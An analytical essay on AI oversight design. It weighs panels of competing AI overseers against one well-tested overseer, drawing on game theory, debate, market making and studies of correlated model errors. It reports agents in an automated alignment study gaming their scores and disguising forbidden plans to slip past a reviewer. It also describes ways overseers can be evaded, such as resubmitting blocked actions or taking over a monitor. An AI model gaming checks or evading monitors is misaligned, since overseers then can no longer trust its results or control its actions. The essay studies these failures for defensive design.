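Consulting models with different biases does not always give a user the same benefit if their developers ignore one another. An appendix to *Emergent Alignment via Competition* gives a counterexample in which a judge hears from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. Two-thirds of defendants are guilty, and a correct verdict is worth 2 to the judge and a wrong one 1. The prosecutor benefits only from convictions, by 2 if the defendant is guilty and 1 if not. The defence lawyer benefits only from acquittals, by 2 if the defendant is innocent and 1 if not. Their values add up to the judge's, so the condition holds.

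Suppose the prosecutor and the defence lawyer each plan as if the judge will hear nobody else. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge already leans towards conviction. The defence lawyer says "innocent" for every innocent defendant and for half of the guilty ones. After hearing "innocent", the judge thinks guilt and innocence equally likely and, by assumption, acquits. She averages 5/3, compared with 2 if she knew the truth. She would average the same 5/3 by convicting everyone without listening to either lawyer.

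Competition gives the prosecutor a reason to tell the truth. Half of the guilty defendants now go free, and the prosecutor averages 2/3. Telling the truth would convict all of them and raise that average to 4/3. The judge benefits only if the prosecutor knows about the defence lawyer and responds.

An operator who buys five models from five developers for a panel of AI overseers can still be in the judge's position if each developer designed its model without regard to the others. The theory predicts a benefit from competition only when developers expect to lose influence over the user's decisions to a more informative rival.

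### How well the condition fits actual models

Collina and colleagues tested whether weighted averages of AI judgements come closer to a user's values than any single AI does. One experiment used 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset. GPT-4.1-mini, prompted to act as an ordinary person with common sense, scored each scenario from 0 to 100, and the researchers treated these scores as the user's values. Another model then reworded the prompt 100 times to create 100 simulated AIs. A second experiment used average human ratings from the film database MovieLens as the user's values, again with 100 reworded prompts.

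The researchers chose the best weights on part of the data and tested them on the rest. With all 100 simulated AIs, the best non-negative combination cut the mean squared error by about 52% on ETHICS and 75% on MovieLens, compared with the best single AI. Because this measure squares the errors, a 75% cut roughly halves the typical error. The best combinations used only about 18 of the 100 AIs on ETHICS and 26 on MovieLens. A simple average did worse than the best single AI on MovieLens, so an operator who gives every model an equal vote shouldn't expect the same improvement.

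These experiments show that differently worded prompts produce errors that partly cancel. They are weaker evidence about competing companies. On ETHICS, the same model played the user and all her advisers. The researchers also tried more varied instructions, such as judging like a utilitarian or a legal analyst, and got similar results, but these were still different prompts for a language model, not products from rival developers.

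The third dataset, OpinionQA, is closer to the real question because it compares people's answers to American opinion surveys with those of nine language models. Across four groups of questions, with 50 randomly chosen people for each, the best non-negative combination of models consistently came closer to a person's answers than the best single model did. But the experiments measured average error, while ε in the theorem is the largest error on any action in any state. An overseer that matches the user's values almost everywhere but badly misjudges one dangerous action would have a small average error and a large ε.

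Collina and colleagues also show how the condition could arise by chance. If every developer aims for the user's values and their errors are random, with no shared bias, the average of enough models will be close to those values. For a choice between two actions with two possible states, their formula says we need 254 independent models before we can be 95% sure that ε is at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Fewer might be enough in practice, but no market has anywhere near 254 independently developed frontier models.

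To test the theorem about choosing a single model, the researchers computed equilibria for small invented markets and one based on MovieLens, with up to six providers. They looked for the equilibrium that was worst for the user, and she always received at least the guaranteed value, sometimes exactly that. Adding a second provider usually helped a good deal. The simulations confirm that the guarantee holds in games small enough to solve, but they used an algorithm to compute each provider's best available move and did not test real companies or language models.

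### One model for many users

The original theory has a single user, but most developers sell the same model to many. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, find that sharing a model among users can undo the benefit of competition. In their example, two users need the same piece of information, and two providers have it. Provider 1 gains a little if user 1 learns it but loses more if user 2 does. Provider 2 has the opposite preference.

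Suppose there are two providers and two users. If the providers can give each user a different model, provider 1 informs user 1 and provider 2 informs user 2. But when each provider has to release one model for everybody, informing one user informs both, and each provider would lose more than it gains. Both therefore stay silent, and the users learn nothing. Competition can still protect users of a common model, but only under stronger conditions, including that each provider's values are close to a non-negative combination of its users' values. When Collina and colleagues tested this condition on OpinionQA, the errors were about 40% larger than under the weaker condition that suffices for personalised models.

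Open challenge conflicts with tailoring a model to one client, because outsiders can look for faults only in a version they have access to, and a tailored model is harder for them to examine. An operator who wants the protection of both may have to choose one.

This follow-up also lets providers have different information, which is closer to how AI overseers differ in practice, but its guarantee covers only information that all the relevant providers share. If only one model can detect a fault, the theorem doesn't guarantee that its provider will reveal it. An operator needs some other incentive for that, such as a bounty.

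### Facts that advisers can hide but not fake

An older line of economic research studies advisers who can withhold evidence but can't forge it. A manufacturer, for example, can hide a failed safety test but can't produce a certificate for a test its product didn't pass. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examine when competition among such advisers brings out all the relevant facts.

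Their answer depends on the decision-maker. Someone who understands the subject and the advisers' motives may not need competition. She can assume that missing evidence is bad news, which gives anyone with good news a reason to show it. Someone without that understanding can still be misled when there are several advisers, since they may all prefer to hide the same fact. Competition can make up for this lack of understanding if the advisers' interests are sufficiently opposed, because whatever one hides, another will want to reveal. It can also do so if the decision-maker is trying to promote the advisers' welfare. Otherwise she needs both competition and scepticism.

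Milgrom and Roberts' result doesn't cover advisers who can lie without being caught, so the form of the evidence matters for AI oversight. If a challenger supplies an input that reliably reproduces a fault, the adjudicator can check it, and a rival can do the same for a fault the first challenger left out. A fluent explanation of why an action was harmful is much easier to fake.

### One honest party and a referee

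Computer science offers a much stronger guarantee for a narrower problem. A client that lacks the computing power for a long calculation pays two or more servers to run it. *Refereed delegation of computation* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2013) shows how the client can be sure of the right answer as long as at least one server is honest, even without knowing which one.

The basic method narrows a disagreement to a single step that a referee can check. Each server records the calculation's state after every step and commits to that record, so it can't alter the record later. If the servers' final answers differ, the referee compares their records at the halfway point. If the records match there, the dispute lies in the second half; otherwise, it lies in the first. The referee keeps halving the disputed stretch in this way. For a calculation of a billion steps, about 30 comparisons isolate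 one step that both servers start from the same state but finish with different results. The referee then carries out that step to find out which server was wrong.

Canetti and colleagues built a prototype called Quin for Windows programs and found it practical on live cloud servers. For a restricted class of calculations, they also designed a version that needs only one round of messages and whose security doesn't depend on unproven cryptographic assumptions. Known one-round methods with a single server do depend on such assumptions, so the second server gives the client a stronger guarantee than those methods can. A later paper, *Refereed Delegation of Computation Using Smart Contracts*, uses a program running on a blockchain as the referee.

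The client needs almost no skill, and the referee only has to carry out one step correctly. But if the servers collude and all return the same wrong answer, the referee has no dispute to settle and the client accepts the answer. The same thing would happen without collusion if honest servers all ran the same faulty program.

AI oversight can borrow the method where a dispute comes down to something mechanical, such as whether a program passes a given test, but many disputes don't. Most of the misses that Anthropic examined were about whether the user had consented to a command, and repeated halving can't reduce that question to a single step that a machine can check.

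### Debate between AIs

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI safety via debate in 2018 as a way around this. Two AIs take turns arguing about a claim, and a human judge chooses the winner. Each AI can gain only by beating the other. As Collina and colleagues summarise it, the hope is that honesty will be the winning strategy because refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly. The judge settles a small point that the debaters have isolated instead of checking the whole argument.

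In later theoretical papers from 2024 and 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras try to establish when this hope is justified. They study which problems give the honest side a winning strategy that needs only limited computing power and a limited number of human judgements. The 2025 paper concentrates on obfuscation, in which a dishonest debater hides an error in an argument so complicated that the honest side can't locate it.

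Debate is designed to prevent collusion by making one side's win the other's loss, but this works only if training really leaves the debaters with nothing to gain from cooperating. It also needs a judge who is right about the small questions, because both debaters will learn to appeal to any consistent bias the judge has. A debater tries to be declared the winner, while a provider in Collina and colleagues' drug-company game cares about what the user does and gains nothing merely from being consulted.

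### Market making between AIs

Market making replaces the judge's verdict with a changing probability. *From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) tested a simple version. One model, the market maker, estimates the probability that a claim is true and explains its reasoning. A second model, the trader, then writes the argument most likely to shift that estimate. The market maker reconsiders, and the process repeats until its last three estimates are within 0.2 of one another or it has made ten estimates. The process involves no money, and the trader gets no reward for being right.

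Gho and colleagues compared the accuracy of the market maker's initial and final answers on five sets of questions about facts, common sense and ethics. Qwen models gained an average of 6 to 10 percentage points. GPT models gained about 1 to 3 points on four sets and lost 1 point on the fifth. Results varied much more between individual models. Qwen 14B gained 20 points on questions of justice, while the open model gpt-oss-20b lost accuracy on four of the five sets. The researchers also report that market making was up to 8% more accurate than debate.

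Some of the gain may come from having more time to think, since the main comparison was with the market maker's first answer. The experiment also involved less competition than its name suggests, because the same model played both roles in every trial. The trader was therefore unlikely to correct mistakes that arose from something the two had in common. Every question had two possible answers and a known solution, which everyday oversight usually lacks. Gho and colleagues assumed that both models took part in good faith. They did not test what happens when a trader, told to move the estimate as far as possible, finds that a false argument moves it furthest.

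## The case for one well-tested overseer

An operator can put the same effort into one model instead of making several compete. Developers who use their own models to supervise and repair other models come closest to this position, and Anthropic is the clearest example. In August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering there, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*. Claude led 26% of the company's model research and development, meaning it could complete most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. Anthropic says it might want Claude to align its own stronger successors once Claude surpasses the best human researchers at alignment research.

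Anthropic's work indirectly supports the case for a single overseer by showing how fast one developer can fix a model's faults once it can measure them. Anthropic does not, however, argue against competition.

### Using AI models to repair other models

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether Claude Opus 4.8 could find ways to train small open models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour: sycophancy, compliance with jailbreaks, obedience to commands hidden in documents, power seeking, deception, unsupported claims, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) and concealing uncertainty.

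Five copies of Claude worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, a copy read a survey of earlier research and a leaderboard of results, then wrote a short paper proposing a method. Another instance of the same model read the code and rejected any method that used test data or answers from a stronger model. The copy then had about 30 minutes to train the small model, and a separate program scored the result.

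A method's score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed. A model that starts at 0.4 on a test and reaches 0.7 has closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the scores from three to five tests with a geometric mean, which drops to zero if a method fails to improve any one of them. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reports closing 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure.

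For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose methods. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, and Claude's best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Claude cost about $4 an hour and the researchers $150. On deception, Anthropic reports that Claude closed 85% of the gap, counting the best of many attempts in each run, while six people's ideas closed 20% on average. Comparing only the best methods, Anthropic says Claude's was 20% better. The people also had no chance to revise their ideas after seeing results, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest.

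A second experiment is closer to what developers would want in practice. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data, and the best one closed 65% of the gap. Anthropic's full training closed 72% in the released version. These scores probably overstate Sonnet 5's success, because they come from the same kind of simulated audit on which it was trying to improve the model's results. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an earlier system that also reduced sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak with little human help.

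If an operator collects enough of an overseer's misses to build a test, the same methods may be able to repair the overseer. They are much less useful for a fault nobody has noticed, because the agents need a test to improve against. Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare failures among the main obstacles, and a version of their paper has the narrower title *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). The repairs may also have made the models worse at following instructions. Scores for this fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, but the test was too small to establish that the drops were real.

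The arrangement also relies heavily on one family of models. Claude Opus 4.8 devised the methods, approved the code and later reviewed the records for cheating, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran and judged the simulated audits. The review found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent re-ran the same method, hoping to score higher by chance, and in eight it tried to get a forbidden plan past the reviewer by disguising it. None of the 39 produced a reported result. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

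*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that this kind of research can fail even if the AI is not trying to sabotage it. The results may look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice, so the developer becomes confident in an unsafe model. Anthropic has already had a version of this problem. In its assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents, it says its pre-release audits did not reveal misalignment as severe as it later found. It has since added tests for that behaviour, including a hacking exercise that cannot be solved within the rules. A single developer can evidently learn from a missed problem, but Anthropic did so after the models were in use.

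### What an operator gains by using one overseer

An operator with a single overseer can concentrate its testing on that system. Five models from five developers, each updated four times a year, require 20 rounds of testing a year, compared with four for a single model. The operator can reuse the same seeded faults for all five, so measuring their miss rates need not take much more work. It is harder to share the work of finding out why each model missed a fault and correcting it, especially when the operator has no access to the model's weights.

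A single overseer also makes responsibility clearer. If it passes a fault, the operator knows which developer must explain and fix it. If a panel passes the fault by four votes to one, each of the four developers can say that its own vote made no difference. But the developer of a single overseer may also control most of the evidence about its failures, and clear responsibility is of limited use if outsiders never learn that anything went wrong. thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* recounts that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and said that AI companies are not nearly careful enough.

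A single overseer also keeps private information with one party, an advantage that Buterin concedes. To judge whether an agent should send a file, an overseer may have to read medical records, trade secrets or details of an unrepaired security flaw. A panel of five commercial models could expose that material to five companies. The operator can avoid this by running several open models on its own servers, but this excludes models whose developers don't release their weights.

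Cost is a weaker argument for a single overseer. In the example of 10,000 decisions a month, five overseers need 50,000 checks, but a check by a model is cheap compared with an hour of a specialist's time. The larger expense is reviewing disputed decisions, and a panel can reduce or multiply those depending on how it combines its votes.

Open entry also lets attackers in. Someone could submit a model that answers honestly for months, earns a large weight in the combined verdict, and then approves one harmful action. A jury that checks a small sample would probably see only the honest answers. Buterin's market makes this costly but does not rule it out. An operator with one overseer can refuse unknown suppliers, though it then depends entirely on the supplier it chose.

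### How extra checkers can lower safety

After the attacks of September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that extra guards could increase the danger they were meant to reduce. He gave three reasons: an added component can cause the whole system to fail, people do less when they know others are also responsible, and organisations take more risks once they feel protected.

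A spare engine can keep an aircraft flying if another stops, but it is also one more engine that could catch fire and destroy the aircraft. Arms Control Wonk's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2009) retells a case from Sagan's earlier work. The US Strategic Air Command kept a bomber circling over its early-warning radar at Thule so that, if the base stopped reporting, the crew could check whether an attack had destroyed it. The bomber crashed about seven miles from the radar. If it had hit the radar, commanders might have concluded that a Soviet attack had begun.

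An AI overseer with access to the system it protects could do similar damage. Suppose each overseer has a 1% monthly risk that an attacker takes it over and uses its access to switch off all checking, so that all 100 faults pass. With one overseer, the average number of missed faults rises from 10 to 10.9 a month. Suppose also that any overseer can block a decision, and that adding more overseers catches four of the ten faults the first one misses, while no available model catches the other six. With five overseers, the average is 10.6, hardly better than with one. With ten it is 15, because the last five catch nothing new and each gives the attacker another way in.

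The operator can remove most of this danger by isolating the overseers, so that an attacker who takes over one controls only its vote. Bunn (2004) argues similarly in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that a larger guard force is more likely to include a traitor but also has enough people to require two at any critical task. One traitor among five guards could be disastrous, while one among 20 would probably matter much less.

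Sagan's second reason is that reviewers may put in less effort when they know others are checking the same work. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, gives the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed apparently because switches were installed upside down, even though more than 100 people had reviewed it. Norman suspects that the number of reviewers was part of the problem, but we can't tell from this one crash whether fewer reviewers would have caught the mistake.

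Bunn shows that the benefit of adding guards depends on how much each addition reduces every guard's effectiveness. In Sagan's model, one guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers the effectiveness of every guard by 15 percentage points. Two guards are then 60% effective each and 84% effective together. Five are about 56% effective together, and six are useless. If each addition instead cuts every guard's effectiveness to 85% of its previous value, the combined figure rises to about 92% and then falls slowly. If each addition cuts it to 95% of its previous value, the combined figure soon approaches 100% and stays there for any likely number of guards. Bunn notes that nobody has published data showing which assumption is right, and suggests using mock attacks to find out.

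For AI overseers, seeded faults could serve the same purpose. If two overseers err independently and either can block a decision, they do worse than the original overseer, which misses 10% of faults, only if each misses more than about 32%, since 0.32 × 0.32 is about 0.10. A model does not get bored, and the approval model in Anthropic's test of paid coders stayed equally alert throughout a session, but the people around it can still become less careful. A developer may skip an expensive round of tests because four other models will check the same items, or an operator may loosen every overseer's settings to reduce false alarms.

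Anthropic also reports that teams of AI agents working towards a common goal produced more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents did. Those agents were doing the work rather than checking it, so the finding is only weak evidence about panels of overseers.

The third reason is that protection encourages operators to take more risk. If a panel cuts the miss rate from 10% to 5% and the operator responds by doubling the number of decisions, ten faults a month still get through. If the operator triples the number, 15 do. The operator gets more useful work done, but the people harmed by the missed faults may not share in that gain. A single overseer with a good test record can lead its operator to take the same risk, so this is more an argument against overconfidence than against panels.

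Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, put all three mechanisms into a computer simulation of guards and infiltrators. Only infiltration reduced security on its own. Reduced effort wasted guards and made infiltration worse, while greater risk-taking left the system closer to the point where it could fail. Security recovered when managers' ability to control the guards grew with the number of guards. The simulation used invented values and assumed that each guard's effectiveness never falls below 55%, which helps explain why reduced effort did not cause a collapse. The practical advice still applies to AI panels, whose operators should add overseers only as fast as they can test and isolate them.

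### Why the voting rule matters

The table applies three voting rules to the 10,000-decision case, with five overseers that each miss 10% of faults and wrongly block 5% of sound decisions. Their errors are assumed to be independent.

| Rule | Missed faults | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One overseer alone | 10 | 495 |
| Five overseers, one approval is enough | 41 | 0 |
| Five overseers, majority decides | 1 | 11 |
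| Five overseers, one objection blocks | 0 | 2,240 |

When one approval is enough, an attacker needs to fool only the weakest model. If a model that misses 40% of faults replaces one of the five, about 61 of the 100 faults get through. Improving the other four can never bring that number below 40. An operator may adopt the one-approval rule by accident, for example by letting an agent resubmit a blocked action to other overseers until one accepts it.

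If a single objection is enough to block a decision, the panel catches almost every bad decision but raises more than four times as many false alarms as the single overseer. Human reviewers who can check 100 cases a month would have to leave more than 2,100 sound decisions blocked. A hostile entrant could also stop all work by objecting to every decision.

If five models err independently, a majority vote misses far fewer faults and raises far fewer false alarms than one overseer, and an attacker would have to fool three models. This is the strongest reply to the case for a single overseer, but it depends on that independence. If all five models erred on exactly the same items, each panel would miss ten faults and raise 495 false alarms, the same as one model, at five times the price. Actual panels fall somewhere in between and often do not beat their best member.

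### One main overseer, open to challenge

An operator can keep the advantages of one overseer and still let others look for its mistakes. The main overseer decides every case immediately, and others can then challenge its decisions under the operator's access rules. The operator adds each confirmed fault to its tests and retrains the overseer. Before releasing the new version, the operator reruns all the old tests to make sure the retraining has not caused other misses.

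Outsiders thus supply examples of failures for which no test exists, which Chen and colleagues' automated researchers lack. Anthropic's exercise with Apollo Research followed part of this pattern. Boston 25 News reports that Anthropic has since promised to embed outside evaluators to monitor its safety work, though this differs from a challenge open to anyone.

In the 10,000-decision case, suppose challengers find six of the ten missed faults and also file 30 mistaken reports. Checking all 36 reports leaves 64 of the month's 100 human reviews for blocked decisions, which would release about 54 sound ones. Four faults remain undetected, but each of the six confirmed ones can help prevent similar faults in later months.

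Hostile challengers can waste the adjudicator's time, but they can't approve anything, so the weakest participant no longer determines what gets approved. The overseer's developer may still reduce its own effort and leave outsiders to search for faults. Making the developer pay the bounties would give it a reason to find them first.

A challenge can't undo an irreversible decision, so for these the operator could borrow Bunn's two-person requirement and have a second model approve them too. If 200 of the 10,000 decisions are irreversible, with the usual share of faults, the second model would add only about nine false alarms a month. If the two models' errors are independent, missed faults among these decisions would fall from one every five months to about one every four years, but there would be no improvement if both models miss the same faults.

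## Do different AI models make different mistakes?

A majority vote among five overseers cuts missed faults from ten a month to one, but only if the overseers err independently. Researchers have found that language models from different developers sometimes err on different items, but share so many mistakes that nine models can provide only about as much information as two independent judges.

### Counting effective votes

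The effective number of votes is how many independent judges would carry as much information as a given panel of correlated ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, borrows the formula from survey sampling, where interviewing five members of one household tells a pollster less than interviewing five strangers:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here k is the number of judges and ρ (rho) is the average correlation between two judges' errors. To find ρ, we score each judge 1 for every item it gets wrong and 0 for every item it gets right, correlate the scores for every pair of judges, and take the average. ρ is 1 when all the judges err on exactly the same items, and 0 when a judge is just as likely to err on an item whether or not another judge got it wrong.

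The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging k independent judges divides the variance of a single judge's error by k. If every pair of judges has errors with correlation ρ, averaging multiplies the variance by (1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k instead. The effective number of votes is the number of independent judges that would give the same variance.

Kohli measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine models, so the panel has 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. Five models with the same average correlation would have 1.95, and adding more could never raise the total above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

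The formula alone doesn't determine how many faults will get through, because that also depends on the voting rule. In the case of 10,000 decisions a month, suppose two overseers each miss 10% of the 100 faults and either can block a decision. A fault passes only if both miss it, which has probability p² + ρp(1 − p), where p is each overseer's miss rate and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With independent errors the probability is 0.01, so one fault passes. With a correlation of 0.391 it is about 0.045, so about 4.5 faults pass. The second overseer then stops about 5.5 of the faults the first one misses each month, instead of nine.

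Adding the second overseer also raises the number of sound decisions blocked from 495 to about 781. Independent overseers would block more, about 965, because they would seldom object to the same sound decision. The table includes the least and most correlated pairs among Kohli's nine models.

| Correlation between two overseers' errors | Missed faults | Sound decisions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1.0 | 965 |
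| 0.161 (least correlated pair) | 2.4 | 890 |
| 0.391 (average pair) | 4.5 | 781 |
| 0.603 (most correlated pair) | 6.4 | 682 |
| 1 (identical errors) | 10.0 | 495 |

These figures assume the same correlation for misses and false alarms. That correlation comes from a test of judging sentences, so the figures show the size of the effect but don't predict how real overseers would perform.

For a majority vote among five overseers, we also need to know how often three or more err together. One common model, the beta-binomial, assumes that some items are harder than others for every overseer. With a correlation of 0.391, it predicts that the majority misses about seven faults and blocks about 350 sound decisions, compared with one and 11 if errors were independent. So correlation removes most of the benefit of majority voting.

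### Choosing the same wrong answer

The largest study of shared errors, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), covers more than 350 models. It measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, pairs did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, pairs did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

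This measure differs from ρ, which depends only on whether both models were wrong. When a question has many possible answers, mistakes are unlikely to win a vote unless models share them. When overseers can only approve or block, any two that are wrong about the same case have made the same mistake.

Shared components explain some of the overlap. Meta built one Llama model from another's language model, and the two gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions they both got wrong. But a Google model and one from the company Writer did so on 99.9%, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

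Kim and colleagues also estimated which features of a pair of models predict shared errors. On Helm, coming from the same company raised agreement by only about 2 percentage points. If both were one standard deviation more accurate than average, agreement rose by about 14 points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, accuracy mattered less, adding about 5 points, while a shared company added 7 and a shared architecture 8.

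Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Their similarity measure corrects for the fact that accurate models agree often simply because both are right:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models give the same answer when each picks at random, using the probabilities it assigns to the options. Expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. A similarity of zero means the two models agree no more often than independent models would.

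Suppose two models agree on 90% of four-option questions. If each is 90% accurate, we should expect them to agree on 81% by chance, so their similarity is 0.46. If each is 50% accurate, we should expect them to agree on 33% by chance, so their similarity is 0.85.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both question sets, and question difficulty explained little of the rise. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

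An operator who builds a panel from the most accurate models may therefore be choosing the ones whose mistakes overlap most, even if no developer intends this and the models don't coordinate. The overlap also helps attackers, because an attack that works on one model often works on others. Both studies date from 2025 and mostly used multiple-choice questions, so they don't establish how similar the errors of today's best models are, especially when those models judge actions.

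Correlated models also tend to reject the same things. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each used a randomly chosen language model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if every employer had picked applicants at random. Some of those rejected may have been unsuitable. Still, a sound decision blocked by one overseer may also be blocked by the next.

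### When the judge shares the error

Shared errors matter even with a single overseer, because the overseer may make the same mistake as the model it checks. Kim and colleagues tested this by treating one model's answers as the answer key for the others. When a model makes the same mistake as the judge, the judge marks it correct. Judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. They underrated more accurate models, because a judge with the wrong answer marks the right one wrong.

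Goel and colleagues tested a more realistic arrangement, in which nine judges marked written answers from 39 models without seeing the correct solutions. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of answers from a smaller Qwen model as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, where the researchers knew the right answers, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and Llama scored 51%, so the judge had ranked the two models in the wrong order.

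All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were more similar to their own, even after Goel and colleagues accounted for the models' accuracy. The remaining correlation between similarity and score ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across the judges. Using a judge from another company is therefore not enough to make the scores impartial. The study doesn't prove that similarity causes the higher scores, and its judges were open models with at most 72 billion parameters.

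This bias could distort a market for AI models. If an AI judge decides which model wins customers, a developer can gain by making its model more like the judge, even if the model then shares the judge's mistakes. Buterin's human jury avoids this, as long as the jurors don't rely on AI themselves.

Differences between models are also useful in training. Goel and colleagues had small models label training data for larger ones, across 12 model pairs and 15 tasks. The larger model improved more on tasks where the two models' mistakes had been less similar. Its average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the smaller model's 79.2%, so it had evidently combined some of the smaller model's knowledge with its own.

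### Nine judges and the best of them

Kohli's panel of AI judges included GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, two Llama 4 models, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and most of their developers have since released stronger ones. In two of the four tests, MNLI and SNLI, the judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. In the third, AlphaNLI, they chose the more plausible explanation of some events. For these three tests, 100 people had labelled each item, and Kohli treated their majority answer as correct. In the fourth test, RewardBench, the judges chose the better of two AI responses.

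| Test | Majority vote of nine | Best single judge | Predicted vote if errors were independent | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

The panel beat its best member only once, by 0.2 percentage points, well within chance variation. On MNLI, removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points. Gemini's errors overlapped heavily with those of Claude and GPT-4o, so it often voted for a wrong answer that was already ahead.

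This is good evidence for using one well-tested overseer, but the operator first has to find out which model is best. Kohli could do that because the correct answers were known, and an operator with good ground truth may also do better with the best model alone. An operator who can't test the models is better off using all nine than picking one at random, because the panel beat the nine judges' average of about 67.5% on MNLI by 4.5 points.

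All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items, and they were wrong on about 9% of those. Kohli calculates that a unanimous panel would be wrong only about 0.02% of the time if the judges' errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found the same problem with ten open-weight judges, which had 3.51 effective votes, so ten votes in favour should give an operator only about as much confidence as three or four independent ones.

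Adding more judges doesn't solve this. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used the same three collections of human-labelled items as Kohli and found that 32 models had only 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes. They also estimated that the panel was worth 2.3 to 3.75 people at reproducing how human opinion divides on each item, and 4.2 to 6.5 people at matching the variety of people's departures from the average human answer. They warn that a panel can do well on variety while its average answer remains far from the human one.

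Human panels did better on Kohli's measure. Ten people carried between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, depending on the test, which implies an average correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. But Kohli estimated this by drawing ten human labels at random for each item, rather than following the same ten people across items. Kohli also treated the majority human label as the correct answer, so if most people shared a misconception, models that disagreed with it would be marked wrong.

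### Do models make the same bad forecasts?

Forecasting avoids that problem because events eventually show which forecasts were right. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions from the prediction site Metaculus. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro states that the three models were worth about 1.3 independent forecasters, but the formula above gives 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77), or 1.18.

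Spiro compares this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research. The human crowd on Metaculus was also more accurate, with an average squared error of 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best model. However, the models saw only each question and its background, while the people could follow the news and revise their forecasts.

The correlation of 0.77 probably exaggerates how many blind spots the models share. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so two forecasters who sensibly give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads will have identical errors however it lands. The models may also have learned some outcomes during training, since all the questions had already closed. Spiro flagged 27% of the questions as likely leaks, but excluding them left the average correlation almost unchanged,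 at 0.78.

The study also suggests that the models learned some of their errors from people. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, human forecasters tended to overestimate and underestimate on the same kinds of question as the models later did, with a correlation of 0.87. After the release, the correlation was −0.28. Both figures are based on only five categories of question, and the first could be due to chance.

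### When the lone right answer loses the vote

If models share most of their mistakes, the few right answers that go against the majority become more valuable. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 305 four-option questions. The models ranged from 2024 releases to newer systems such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and none could look anything up.

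| Method | Correct answers | Share of 305 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of 15 models | about 257 | 84.3% |
| Best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro | about 276 | 90.5% |
| At least one of the 15 models right | about 300 | 98.4% |

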